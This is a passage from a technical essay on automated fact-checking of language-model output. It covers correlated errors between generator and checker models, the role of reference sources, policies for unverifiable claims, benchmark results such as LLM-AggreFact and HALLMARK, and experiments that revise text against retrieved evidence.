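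The detection rate may also change. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, had 15 models judge one another's answers without reference material. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics solutions written by the small Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those written by the stronger Qwen3-32B. Weak models tended to contradict themselves, whereas strong ones built a consistent argument on an early mistake. The two Qwen models are related, which may exaggerate this drop, but the pattern held for nearly all the checkers and on knowledge questions too. If detection fell to 40% in the right-hand column of the table, only 4% of flags would be correct.

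False alarms matter most when the checker rejects a whole answer because of one flagged claim. Suppose an answer has 20 claims, all true, and the checker's errors are independent from claim to claim. The chance that it flags none of them is 0.9^20, or 12%, so it rejects 88% of such answers. It rejects 97% of answers with exactly one false claim, so a rejection is only weak evidence of an error. With the better generator, 82% of 20-claim answers would be entirely correct before any checking. The checker would pass only about 10% of all answers, and 4% of those would still contain an error.

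False alarms probably cluster in practice, for instance because the source covers one subject badly. The same number of alarms then falls on fewer answers, so the checker rejects fewer perfect ones. A system that acts on whole answers still needs a far lower false alarm rate than one that deletes single claims. A checker whose false alarms were independent across claims would need a rate of about 0.26% to reject no more than 5% of perfect 20-claim answers.

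### When the checker makes the same mistakes

The detection rate in the formula has to be the rate at which the checker catches this generator's errors. Designers often estimate it from errors that people planted or other models made, which is safe only if the errors the checker misses are unrelated to the ones the generator makes. Two models trained on similar text may both wrongly state that Vannevar Bush was born in Chelsea, in which case the checker would miss the generator's error.

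Suppose half of the generator's errors are of this shared kind, and the checker catches 30% of those and 90% of the rest. Its overall detection rate is then 60%. If 100 of 1,000 claims are false, 40 false claims and 810 true ones pass the check, so 4.7% of the remaining claims are false instead of 2.4%.

Running the checker again helps less than the first run did. Of the 40 surviving errors, 35 are shared. Even if the second run is as likely as the first to catch each kind of error, shared or unshared, it finds only 15 of the 40 and flags another 81 true claims. It therefore removes more than five true claims for each error, compared with 1.5 in the first run.

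Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, calculates this effect for any number of checks. In one example, half the answers are wrong at the start, each check accepts 30% of wrong answers on average, and the verdicts on a wrong answer have a correlation of 0.3. (A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship, and 1 means the verdicts always match.) A designer who assumed the checks were independent would expect 0.24% of the answers that pass five checks to be wrong. The actual figure is 4.7%, about 20 times as high, because the errors that reach the later checks are the ones this kind of checker tends to accept.

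If the checkers never catch some errors, adding more checks cannot bring the error rate below a certain level. In Gutiérrez's example, the generator is wrong 10% of the time and a family of models cannot detect a fifth of those errors, so at least 2% of the original claims stay false. Han shows that more checks can even make results worse. If some correct answers are also likely to be rejected each time, a long series of checks may remove good answers faster than bad ones, even when a single check helps. Gutiérrez and Han both recommend adding a different kind of evidence instead of more checks of the same kind.

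### How far models' errors overlap

Most measurements compare two models answering the same questions, rather than one model checking another's text. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) analysed multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards. On one, with 71 models, two models that were both wrong picked the same wrong option 60% of the time, against 33% for random choices. On the other, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and about 13%. Models from the same company agreed more on their errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

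Random choice is a low baseline for agreement on wrong answers, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared GPT-4.1 with Claude models and allowed for each model's habits in choosing options. The remaining overlap was not statistically significant, but the sample included only 12 shared wrong answers. In fact-checking, a second model won't catch a falsehood that both models accept, whether they accept it because of their training data or because of how the question was worded.

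What matters for checking is how often both models accept a false claim. If they do so individually with probabilities p₁ and p₂ and their errors have correlation ρ, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the probability that both accept it as

p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)]

If one model accepts 10% of false claims and another accepts 5%, both will accept 0.5% of them when their errors are independent. A correlation of 0.3 between their errors raises this to about 2.5%. The maximum is 5%, reached when the first model also accepts every false claim the second accepts. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 models on five datasets and found that, after correcting for a tendency to answer "yes", pairs of models jointly accepted 13.3% of false claims, compared with the 9.3% expected if their errors were independent.

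They also tested the common advice to take the checker from a different model family, using classifiers that read each model's internal activity. With one type of classifier, errors were less correlated in pairs from different families than in pairs from the same family (0.26 against 0.36), but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. In the formula, the share depends on each model's own error rate as well as the correlation, so the extra errors of a less accurate checker from another company can outweigh the benefit of lower correlation.

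Using the generator as its own checker is harder to defend. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), six models checked incorrect answers to questions about medical images without knowing which model had written each one. They were more likely to accept their own errors than those of other models, even after the researchers accounted for how lenient each checker was and how convincing each generator's errors were.

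*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) reports a small experiment in which models looked for 150 errors planted in text and code written by Claude Opus 4.6. Two fresh reviews by Claude together found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7%. If the reviewers' misses had been independent, the mixed pair would have found about 64%. Two reviews by GPT-5.4 found nearly as many errors as the mixed pair, so the gain may come mostly from adding a better reviewer. An automatic matching program counted the detections, and nobody checked its accuracy by hand.

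Larger panels run into the same limit. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. This closely resembles a checker's last step, since the model is given both texts. The average correlation between the models' errors (ρ) was 0.39. A standard formula for the number of independent votes in a panel of k models, k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ], then gives 2.2 votes for nine models, and adding more similar models would never raise the number above 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with the 99.99% that independent voting would imply. People disagree about many of the sentence pairs, so the error rates are higher than one would expect on clear factual claims.

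On questions about Colombian law, a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time, according to *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026). At least one model had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions, but voting could not show which model was right.

A low overlap between graders' errors can look encouraging, but it is hard to interpret without their error rates. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) compared Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 as graders of research and coding work, and found that their sets of wrong verdicts overlapped by 16% and 21% on average. If overlap means the number of verdicts both graders got wrong divided by the number at least one got wrong, independent graders who are each wrong 10% of the time would overlap by 5%, and those wrong 30%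 of the time by 18%. An overlap of 16% could therefore indicate strong dependence or none, depending on the error rates.

The assumption that half of all errors are shared is plausible for some material. In *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (2026), which examined code in the Rust programming language, 55% of the invented software modules came from more than one model, compared with 25% of the other inventions. *HalluScore* (2026) found that related models hallucinated on many of the same questions, with overlaps of 66% to 70% in two families, while GPT-5's overlap with other models was often below 35%. The share depends on the pair of models and the subject, so a designer has to measure it for each system.

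### What an outside source changes

A reference source gives the checker information that doesn't depend on what either model learned in training. In the earlier example, if reading a source let the checker detect 70% of shared errors instead of 30%, its overall detection rate would return to 80% and the remaining error rate to 2.4%.

In *JuryProbe*, Zhou and Lin (2026) tested how references affect the errors that models share. Three small models judged true claims from FEVER and false versions made by changing a number or name. Without references, the models tended to miss the same errors, with correlations of 0.40 for numbers and 0.37 for names. All three accepted the same false claim more often than they would have if their errors were independent: 3 times as often for numbers and 18 times as often for names. When the models received a trusted reference for each claim, they never unanimously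 accepted a false one. This was the best case, because someone had already found the right text. With passages from a simple keyword search, the system accepted fewer false claims than without references, but also fewer true ones.

The checker's errors can again become dependent on the first model's at several points. A checker such as FIRE, which often gives a verdict without searching, still relies on memory for the claims it judges that way. When it does search, a mistaken memory can shape the query. Both models may also have learned the same error from the encyclopedia that the checker consults.

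A checker may rely on its memory even when it has the right passage. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) asked models to grade answers against a supplied reference, then replaced the reference with a false one that the models were still supposed to grade by. On science questions, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8% with randomly chosen replacements and by 22 points with plausible ones. GPT-5's accuracy fell by less than 3 points in every test.

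Much of the loss came from graders rejecting answers that matched the replaced reference. A fact-checker that made this mistake would flag a claim its source supports, such as one about a recent change missing from its training data. The opposite mistake, accepting an answer that the reference contradicts, lets shared errors through. GPT-5's result suggests that newer models handle such conflicts better, but *Task Matters* (2025) found that the later GPT-5.2 had the steepest decline of the models it tested when memory and supplied text disagreed. Its tasks were different, so the two results don't settle whether the problem is shrinking.

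### Claims the source cannot settle

So far, each claim has been either flagged or passed. When there isn't enough evidence to judge a claim, the system can keep it, keep it with a label, or delete it. This choice can affect a large part of a text. LLMpedia's audit reported that 30.5% of claims were unverifiable.

Suppose a text has 100 claims. The source correctly supports 65 and correctly refutes 5, which the system deletes, and it cannot settle the other 30. The result depends on how many of those 30 are true:

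| Policy | Claims shown | If 24 of the 30 are true | If 15 of the 30 are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep | 95 | 6.3% of the text is false; no true claims lost | 15.8% is false; no true claims lost |
| Label | 95, of which 30 carry a label | Same text; 24 labels are on true claims | Same text; 15 labels are on true claims |
| Delete | 65 | Nothing false; 27% of true claims lost | Nothing false; 19% of true claims lost |

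If leaving in a false claim is k times as bad as deleting a true one, the system should delete unsettled claims when the share of them that are true is below k / (k + 1). If the harms are equal, the threshold is 50%. If leaving in a false claim is nine times as bad, as it might be in a medical leaflet, the system should delete unsettled claims unless more than 90% of them are true. That share is hard to estimate because the reference source doesn't settle these claims, so someone has to check a sample of them against other sources.

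Labels preserve content but leave the decision to the reader. Because of the base-rate effect, readers may also start to ignore labels if most labelled claims turn out to be true. A label should at least distinguish missing evidence from contradiction, since a checker that confuses the two makes a text appear to contain more false claims than it does. The checker's instructions in *LLMPEDIA* strictly forbid this confusion and include three worked examples.

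Researchers have measured the cost of deletion with a method called conformal filtering. It scores how well the evidence supports each claim and deletes those below a threshold. Labelled examples determine the threshold, so that a chosen share of answers should contain only supported claims. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) applied it to questions that require several facts, using answers from Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o-mini:

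| Target | Fully supported answers | Claims kept | Answers with any content left |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filtering | 56–76% | All | All |
| 90% | 89–91% | 20–60% | 32–78% |
| 95% | 96–97% | 4–31% | 10–51% |

The ranges cover six combinations of model and dataset. In the worst case, moving from 90% to 95% left only one answer in ten with any content. *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers* (2026) found a similar trade-off when an agent chose its own searches. An empty answer contains no false claims, so the usual measures count it as a success. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026) therefore proposes also reporting how many answers still have content and how many contain enough to answer the question. It also found that the filter became unreliable when the questions differed from the calibration examples or when the supplied material included distracting passages.

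Making a doubtful claim vaguer loses less information than deleting it. If a source says only that Bush was born in Massachusetts, "born in Chelsea, Massachusetts" can become "born in Massachusetts". Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?*, automate this. The model rates its confidence in each claim, writes less specific versions of the doubtful ones and keeps the most specific version that passes a confidence threshold. If none does, it deletes the claim.

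Goren and colleagues tested the method with five models on two sets of long factual answers, and graded the results against Wikipedia. On a score that combines the error rate with the amount of information kept, across all thresholds, the method did up to 35.6% better than deletion. The confidence ratings come from the generator, so an error rated with high confidence will stay in full detail. A checker with a reference source could apply the same idea by keeping the most specific version that the source supports.

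## Tests of checkers against human verdicts

Researchers measure a checker's detection rate and false alarm rate by comparing its verdicts with those of human annotators. The annotators label a set of claims as supported or unsupported, and the checker labels the same claims without seeing their answers. Plain accuracy can mislead because, if 90% of the claims are supported, a checker that passes every claim scores 90% without catching any unsupported ones. Many tests therefore report balanced accuracy, the average of the detection rate and the share of supported claims that the checker passes. A checker that passes every claim or guesses at random would score about 50% on this measure.

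These tests measure how well a checker judges claims. Whether adding the checker improves a chatbot's answers also depends on what the system does with a flagged claim and on whether the chatbot's mistakes resemble those in the test. In some tests, people have already split the text and found the right document, so the score covers only the last step, judging the claim against the document.

### From FActScore to LLM-AggreFact

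FActScore (2023) set the pattern for many later checkers. It splits a model-written biography into short facts, has a language model judge whether Wikipedia passages support each one, and scores the biography by the share of facts supported. FActScore reported that its automatic score came within about two percentage points of the score based on human labels. But this compares two averages, in which wrong verdicts can cancel out. A checker that wrongly accepts ten facts and wrongly rejects ten others still gets the average right.

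A Google DeepMind team compared individual verdicts from SAFE (2024), which searches Google instead of Wikipedia, with those of crowd workers. The two agreed on 72% of about 16,000 facts. The team then re-examined 100 of the disagreements and sided with SAFE in 76 and with the crowd workers in 19. However, the team had developed SAFE itself, and it could search the whole web, while the crowd workers had used only Wikipedia. If the 100 cases were typical of the disagreements, the crowd workers' labels were wrong for about 21% of all the facts, so even a perfect checker could have agreed with them on at most about 79%.

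MiniCheck (2024) judges claims against a supplied document, without searching. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) reports that MiniCheck matched GPT-4 at this task after training on synthetic examples. *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (Oukelmoun, Semmar and De Chalendar, 2026) distinguishes this kind of test from FActScore's, which measures agreement with general knowledge.

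The MiniCheck paper also introduced LLM-AggreFact, which combines 11 sets of human-labelled claims, each paired with a document. The claims come from sources such as news summaries, meeting summaries, Wikipedia and chatbot answers, and the test portion contains 29,320 of them. A public leaderboard lists each checker's balanced accuracy, averaged across the 11 sets.

### Scores in late 2026

By November 2026, companies' "decision models" held the top places on the leaderboard. A decision model returns a probability for each permitted answer instead of writing text. Hobbs and Hinson compared the leaders with GauntletScore, a system built by their own company that combines three models from different providers. The table shows balanced accuracy overall and on four of the sets:

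| System | Average of 11 sets | News summaries (AggreFact-CNN) | Wikipedia citations (WiCE) | Answers from retrieved text (RAGTruth) | Experts' questions (ExpertQA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GauntletScore | 79.5% | 76.5% | 81.9% | 87.8% | 60.0% |
| nimble-v4-max | 79.5% | 67.6% | 87.1% | 90.5% | 60.4% |
| Clef | 79.0% | 67.3% | 85.8% | 87.3% | 59.0% |
| Decider v1.2 | 78.7% | 65.5% | 87.1% | 89.0% | 60.6% |
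| Jev 1.13.0 | 78.7% | 67.2% | 83.9% | 87.0% | 59.9% |
| d1-ultra | 78.5% | 63.9% | 82.7% | 89.2% | 60.2% |

The averages are too close to rank these systems. The 95% confidence interval for GauntletScore runs from 78.5% to 80.5%, which covers every average in the table. Accuracy differs far more between kinds of text than between systems. All six systems are right nearly 90% of the time on answers written from retrieved text, but on ExpertQA they are about ten points better than guessing.

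In GauntletScore, two decision models check every claim, and a larger general-purpose model also checks it unless both are confident that the document supports it. The system counts a contradiction only if two models find it. Hobbs and Hinson finalized the system before the test and ran it once, which makes the result more trustworthy than those of most companies' tests of their own products. But the larger model did almost as well alone. On a sample of 2,992 claims, it scored 79.6% with a single question per claim, while the full system scored 80.0%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The full system passed 2.7 percentage points more of the supported claims but caught 2.0 points fewer of the unsupported ones.

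Balanced accuracy doesn't show this trade-off, so a designer needs the two rates it averages. Used alone, each of the two decision models passed about 89% of supported claims and caught about 67% of unsupported ones. At those rates, a model checking 1,000 claims, 100 of them false, would flag 67 false claims and 99 true ones. Deleting every flagged claim would lower the error rate from 10% to 4%. That estimate is optimistic for a complete fact-checking agent, because every claim in LLM-AggreFact comes with the document to check it against, and Hobbs and Hinson turned off their system's web search for the test.

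### Where the errors arise

Lin and colleagues built FactArena (January 2026), the comparison of 16 models mentioned above, to test the earlier steps as well. Each model split 400 complex claims, drew up evidence with the help of one search result, and gave a verdict with reasons. For each step, a panel of four language models compared the work of two competitors at a time and picked the better one. Lin and colleagues turned the results into chess-style ratings.

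Gemini 2.5 Pro had the most correct verdicts (66.5%) but ranked fourth overall. GPT-o3 ranked first with 65.0% correct, and DeepSeek-R1 ranked second with only 55.1%. These ratings depend on the preferences of a panel of judging models. In a check of 100 comparisons, the panel's choice matched that of human experts 75% of the time.

The accuracy figures are low for a task with two possible answers, and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 34.7%. The test design probably explains much of this. The models received only the title and snippet of the top search result, and had instructions to reject a claim if any part of it lacked support. With so little evidence, a model that follows those instructions closely will reject many true claims.

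FactArena also tested whether models still judge claims correctly after rewording, using the 85 of the 400 claims that every model had judged correctly. When Lin and colleagues had a model reverse the meaning of these claims, average accuracy fell from 100% to 68%. A checker that recognises a true statement may therefore still accept its opposite.

A claim can lose its meaning when a model splits it into parts. One FactArena claim stated that the goalkeeper Peter Schmeichel was named the world's best in 1992 and 1993, but that people still debate whether those years were the peak of his career, given his later achievements and his family's legacy. The answer key marks it as refuted. GPT-o3 found support for each part and accepted the whole claim, missing what Lin and colleagues call a false relation between the parts. A test that scores only verdicts would count GPT-4o's rejection of the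 claim as a success, but GPT-4o rejected it for a poor reason. It found no evidence for a part about the effect of family ties on career choices in sport, which the original claim doesn't mention.

Splitting a text too finely can also lower a checker's score. In *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (February 2026), FActScore's method produced an average of 22.9 pieces per text, while a model trained for splitting produced 8.1. The same version of MiniCheck then judged both sets of pieces. Its macro-F1, which averages F1 over the labels so that rare labels count as much as common ones, was 65.5% with FActScore's splitting and 71.8% with the trained model's.

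In most of these tests, a text counted as supported only if every piece of it did, so splitting a text into more pieces gives the checker more chances to reject it by mistake. If each piece of a true text has an independent 3% chance of a false alarm, the checker wrongly rejects 22% of true texts split into 8 pieces and 50% of those split into 23.

After splitting a claim into pieces, a checker has to match evidence to each piece. Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026) studied this step in *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, using 399 claims posted on Twitter during breaking news. One post reported that a Germanwings jet carrying 148 people had crashed in southern France on its way from Barcelona to Düsseldorf. A language model split the claim into four pieces, and annotators marked the sentences in news articles that settled each one. For the number of people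 on board, the deciding sentence gives 144 passengers and six crew. A checker usually has to find that sentence itself, among several paragraphs about debris, rescue helicopters and the flight recorder.

Akhter and colleagues gave the Qwen3-14B model different combinations of pieces, labels and evidence, then asked for a verdict on the whole claim:

| What the model received with the claim | Macro-F1 |
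|---|---|
| All the evidence, no splitting | 0.56 |
| Pieces with correct labels, all the evidence repeated for each | 0.59 |
| Pieces with correct labels, each with its own evidence | 0.63 |
| Pieces with the model's own labels, all the evidence repeated for each | 0.43 |
| Pieces with the model's own labels, each with its own evidence | 0.60 |

The fourth row is closest to what an ordinary checker does, and its result is much worse than not splitting at all. Qwen labeled the pieces poorly. It caught only 31% of the false ones, and only 28% of the pieces it called false were false. The test contained only about 21 false pieces, so both figures are rough. Matching the evidence reduced the effect of these mistakes, but human annotators had done the matching.

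Akhter and colleagues also conclude that a checker does less harm when it answers "unverified" than when it guesses. This may still be right, but their results on whole claims give it little support. A more cautious model that answered "unverified" for 35% of the pieces, compared with 16% for Qwen, led to nearly the same scores, 0.58 with matched evidence and 0.44 without.

**Retrieval.** Often the necessary passage never reaches the checker. *RT4CHART* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a customer-service answer stating that verified new users can extend a free trial once, by seven days. Supporting this claim takes three sentences of the company's policy. The first limits extensions to the free trial, the second limits them to verified new users, and the third sets the length at seven days. A checker that receives only the first two will report missing evidence for a correct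 claim. The paper's own checker reads a long document in overlapping sections, then reads the whole document again before giving its final verdict. On one test set, the second reading raised the detection rate for faulty answers from 65.5% to 71.8% and barely changed the share of its flags that were right. On a larger set, it made no overall difference.

In *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (August 2026), using passages chosen by human annotators raised accuracy by 14 to 22 percentage points, depending on the model. The test used models from the older Llama 3.1 family. A current model might make better use of imperfect passages, but it still couldn't use passages it wasn't given.

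No search method was best for every kind of claim. On scientific claims, the best system found 73% of the relevant abstracts in its first five results, compared with 22% for a simple word-matching program. On political and other claims from the open web, word matching found 13% and that same system found 7%. For climate claims from social media, the best method placed only 26% of the relevant abstracts in its first 20 results.

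The most accurate model on those climate claims used no evidence. It had learned from labelled examples to predict the verdict from the claim's wording, and was right 61.8% of the time. Poor passages can mislead a checker, and a program can appear to check facts without doing so if the wording of the test claims helps it predict the verdicts.

**Reliance on training data.** A checker may fill a gap in the evidence with what it learned in training. In the Schmeichel case, the judging model criticised GPT-o3 for listing detailed evidence that went beyond the material supplied. The risk is greatest when the facts are newer than the checker's training data. A 2026 test of checkers for academic references measured this risk directly.

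### Checking bibliographic references

Language models often cite papers that don't exist. In late 2025, the company GPTZero examined 4,841 papers accepted by NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and found fabricated references in 53 of them. Several conferences now run automatic checks. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tested such checkers on 2,526 references, some genuine and others with errors of 14 kinds, such as a made-up title, another paper's authors or the wrong conference. The test covers whether each reference is correct, but not whether the cited paper supports the sentence that cites it.

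The table gives results on the main public part of the test, which has 1,119 references. Kim and colleagues ran most of these checks in May 2026 and ran the two that used Claude models alone in September. The last column uses the formula to estimate what share of flags would be correct at a conference where 2% of references are fabricated, the rate they consider realistic.

| Checker | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Share of flags that are right at 2% fabricated |
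|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, from memory | 47.6% | 5.0% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, from memory | 90.6% | 15.4% | 11% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, from memory | 91.6% | 16.1% | 10% |
| GPT-5.4, from memory | 76.7% | 22.8% | 6% |
| GPT-5.1, from memory | 83.7% | 41.1% | 4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, from memory | 91.1% | 70.2% | 3% |
| GPT-5.1 with searches of three databases | 96.7% | 47.8% | 4% |
| bibtex-updater, a rule-based program | 82.0% | 5.1% | 25% |
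| bibtex-updater, then Sonnet 4.6 for unclear cases | 99.0% | 3.7% | 35% |

DeepSeek-V3.2 wrongly rejected 70% of the genuine references, so its high detection rate is nearly useless. Even with the best result in the table, a conference would make about two false accusations for each correct one. Kim and colleagues therefore recommend that a person review every flag.

Access to databases didn't solve the problem. GPT-5.1 could search up to five times per reference, but it tended to flag a paper as soon as one database had no record of it, even though every database lacks some genuine papers. The last two rows show a better use of databases. Bibtex-updater looks for specific conflicts between a reference and the records and marks unclear cases as uncertain, and a model then examines only those cases. However, the HALLMARK team built bibtex-updater alongside the test and regards its scores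 as an upper limit.

Working from memory, the language models gave a verdict on 97% to 100% of references, while bibtex-updater left 14% undecided. The program's detection rate depends on how the test counts those undecided references. It is 82.0% if they all count as accepted and 99.2% if they are left out. The false alarm rate hardly changes, from 5.1% to 5.6%. Reporting only the higher detection rate would hide the 14% of references that someone still has to check.

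The checkers' own beliefs affected their verdicts on genuine papers from 2024 and 2025. GPT-5.1's false alarm rate rose from 41% to 76% on these papers, and eight of the twelve models rejected between 60% and 89% of them. These models seem to have treated unfamiliar papers as fake. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7, which have more recent training data, wrongly rejected only 12% and 7%. They may be better at recognising the limits of their knowledge, or they may have seen these papers in training. Reminding models of their training cutoff date reduced false alarms, but mostly because they then declined to answer.

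The scores also change over time and with the wording of the instructions. The false alarm rate of Opus 4.7 on the main test was 7.2% in May and 15.4% in September, which Kim and colleagues attribute to changes in the hosted service. Rewording the instructions changed a model's false alarm rate by 10 to 37 percentage points, although the ranking of the models stayed nearly the same. A conference that adopts one of these checkers would have to measure the false alarm rate itself, using its own instructions, and repeat the measurement from time to time.

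### Claims less than a day old

Most test claims are old enough that their answers are widely available on the web, and sometimes in the checker's training data. Arya, Yenne and Kumar (2026), in *Designing an Automated Fact-Checking Pipeline for Recent Claims*, also tested their system, RealTiCheck, on recent claims. RealTiCheck uses a language model to search for news articles, judges whether each article supports the claim, and combines the results to label the claim supported or not supported.

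RealTiCheck reached a macro-F1 of 0.81 on existing sets of claims. Using only mainstream news improved the score by 5.9%, using only relevant articles by 14.7%, and doing both by 19.1%. Requiring a majority of the articles to support a claim often gave worse results than requiring a different share.

Arya and colleagues then hired seven professional fact-checkers for six days to judge 174 claims, each less than 24 hours old. Like RealTiCheck, the professionals had to rely on the evidence available at the time. When RealTiCheck required 75% of the evidence to support a claim, the professionals agreed with 88% of its "supported" verdicts. With the threshold at 25%, the F1 score for supported claims was 0.83. It rose to 0.87 on claims where the professionals were unanimous, which were presumably easier.

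These figures measure how well RealTiCheck recognises supported claims, not how well it catches false ones. An F1 score for supported claims also depends heavily on the share of claims that are supported. If 71% of the claims in a test were supported, a program that accepted everything would also score 0.83. Precision is more useful to an editor who wants to know which claims can go through without review. At the strict setting, about one in eight of the claims RealTiCheck accepts would still need to be stopped.

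In a more enthusiastic report from the same month, *Manual fact-checking is over*, Caulfield (2026) describes an agent he built and left running overnight on 82 photos from X. One photo supposedly showed Justin Bieber and Selena Gomez as children in 2004, buying the video game *San Andreas*. The agent found a 2011 interview indicating that Gomez had known Bieber for only about two years. It also noticed Xbox copies of the game on the shelf behind them, an edition that didn't reach shops until June 2005.

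Caulfield calls the results "far beyond what even one person in a thousand could do", though he says the output still requires human validation. He predicts that by the middle of 2027 every fact-checker will be supervising a largely automated process. The Xbox detail is impressive, and the report shows that an agent can produce detailed, sourced explanations without supervision. But it gives no error rate, and the only reviewer was the agent's developer, who had also tuned it on a couple of hundred examples.

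Both reports concern claims that people had already circulated. Others have often investigated or discussed such claims before. Many of Caulfield's photos, for example, were variations on old ones that fact-checkers had debunked. But a model's answer to an ordinary question may contain a wrong date or job title that nobody has discussed, so a checker has no earlier investigation to find. Viral claims also arrive one at a time and have already attracted suspicion, whereas a checker of model-written text has to find a few errors among many unremarkable statements. Good results on viral claims are therefore encouraging evidence about a checker's searching and reasoning, but they don't show how often it would catch a chatbot's mistakes.

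### Errors in the human labels

All these scores treat human labels as correct, but the labels are sometimes badly wrong. RAGTruth, which supplies more than half of the claims in LLM-AggreFact, contains model-written answers with hallucinated passages marked by annotators. Yu and colleagues report that when other researchers re-annotated 408 of the answers, the number of marked passages rose from 86 to 865. If the new labels are right and include the old ones, a detector that found every hallucinated passage would have had a measured precision of only 10% under the old labels. Part of the increase may come from dividing the text into smaller passages, but the original annotators clearly missed many hallucinations.

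Label errors can also inflate a bad checker's score. During an audit of HALLMARK, Kim and colleagues found that 27 references they had labelled as fabricated belonged to real papers. Sonnet 4.6 had flagged 19 of the 27, and Opus 4.7 had flagged 8. The old labels would have counted these false positives as correct detections, raising Sonnet's score more than Opus's.

Some disagreements between checkers and human annotators are about definitions. Annotators labelled as false the claim that the Germanwings jet carried 148 people, but they labelled the whole post true because the crash mattered more than the exact number. A checker following FactArena's instructions, under which one incorrect part makes the whole claim incorrect, would reject the post and be marked wrong. HALLMARK has a similar problem with citations of real papers that give the wrong conference or other incorrect details. If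 flagging such a citation counts as a false positive, bibtex-updater alone ranks above its combination with a language model.

Agreement between annotators gives some idea of how far to trust the labels. Akhter and colleagues had more than one annotator label 300 of their 1,169 pieces and report an agreement of 0.81, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Each of the rest had only one annotator. With labels of that quality, a difference of one or two points between checkers means little. The scores of about 60% on ExpertQA could reflect hard claims, unreliable labels or both.

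Wrong labels distort a test most when the checker makes the same mistakes as the annotators. Suppose 10% of the labels in a test are wrong. A perfect checker scores 90%, since it disagrees with every wrong label. Another checker judges all the correctly labelled claims correctly but repeats half of the annotators' mistakes. It judges only 95% of the claims correctly, but it scores 95% and ranks above the perfect checker. Shared mistakes are more likely when developers train checkers on human labels from the same source as the test, or when a language model helps to write the labels.

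Reviewing only the cases where a model disagrees with the existing labels corrects some errors, but it misses those that the model and the labels share. Yu and colleagues used this method to re-annotate the whole RAGTruth test set. A language model disagreed with the original labels on 1,546 answers (about 58%), and two of the researchers reviewed these. The team kept the other labels. A random check of 70 of them found more than 98% correct, so shared errors were probably rare in this case. SAFE's developers also re-examined only disagreements, so SAFE's 76 wins out of 100 don't measure its accuracy on the 72% of facts where it agreed with the crowd workers.

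## Experiments comparing answers with and without checking

A checker that scores well on labelled claims can still make a system's answers worse, for instance if the system rewrites true claims badly. Researchers measure the effect on answers by having a system answer the same questions with and without the checker, then scoring both versions. Ideally, both versions start from the same draft, so that only the check can explain any difference. The scorers should not know which version they are reading, and they should count both the true and the false claims that disappeared.

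Expert scoring is expensive, so researchers often have a model do it. If the same model did the checking, an apparent gain is almost guaranteed. In the earlier example of 1,000 claims, 100 of them false, the checker flagged 170. Once the system has deleted them, the same checker will find no errors at all, provided its verdicts are consistent. A worthless checker that picks 170 claims arbitrarily and sticks to its choices gets the same result:

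| | Error rate by the checker's own count | True error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Useful checker | 17% → 0% | 10% → 2.4% |
| Worthless checker | 17% → 0% | 10% → 10% |

A different scorer from the same model family will probably inflate the gain less, but it will still tend to miss errors that the checker missed.

### Revision with a source and without one

Gao, Dai and colleagues (2022), in *RARR*, built an early system that revises finished text to fit evidence from the web. PaLM, a Google language model, writes questions covering each part of a passage. For each question, the system fetches five pages through Google Search and keeps the most relevant four-sentence snippet. PaLM then compares the answers implied by the passage and the snippet. If they differ, PaLM revises the passage with as few changes as possible, and the system rejects very large edits. In one example, a passage stated that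 an Indian pay commission submitted its report in 2016. The evidence gave the date as November 2015, so the system changed only the year.

Gao and colleagues found that searching with neutral questions worked better than searching with the original sentences. Searching with a sentence that claimed California produces the most peaches returned an article that repeated the claim. Searching with the question "Which state produces the most peaches?" led to a newer article, which reported that South Carolina had overtaken California.

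Human annotators judged what share of the sentences the retrieved evidence fully supported, before and after editing. The unedited text was also scored against retrieved evidence, so the increase measures the effect of the edits. The annotators also judged whether the revision completely kept the original meaning. The table compares RARR with EFEC, an older editing program that received evidence from the same searches:

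| Text being revised | Sentences supported, RARR | Meaning kept, RARR | Sentences supported, EFEC | Meaning kept, EFEC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM's answers to factual questions | 35% → 43% | 90% | 35% → 48% | 16% |
| PaLM's reasoning on yes-or-no questions | 25% → 32% | 93% | 25% → 52% | 6% |
| Chatbot replies | 13% → 28% | 96% | 13% → 49% | 40% |

EFEC would have ranked first in an experiment that counted only supported sentences and didn't measure what the revision removed. It often achieved this result by reducing a whole passage to one sentence.

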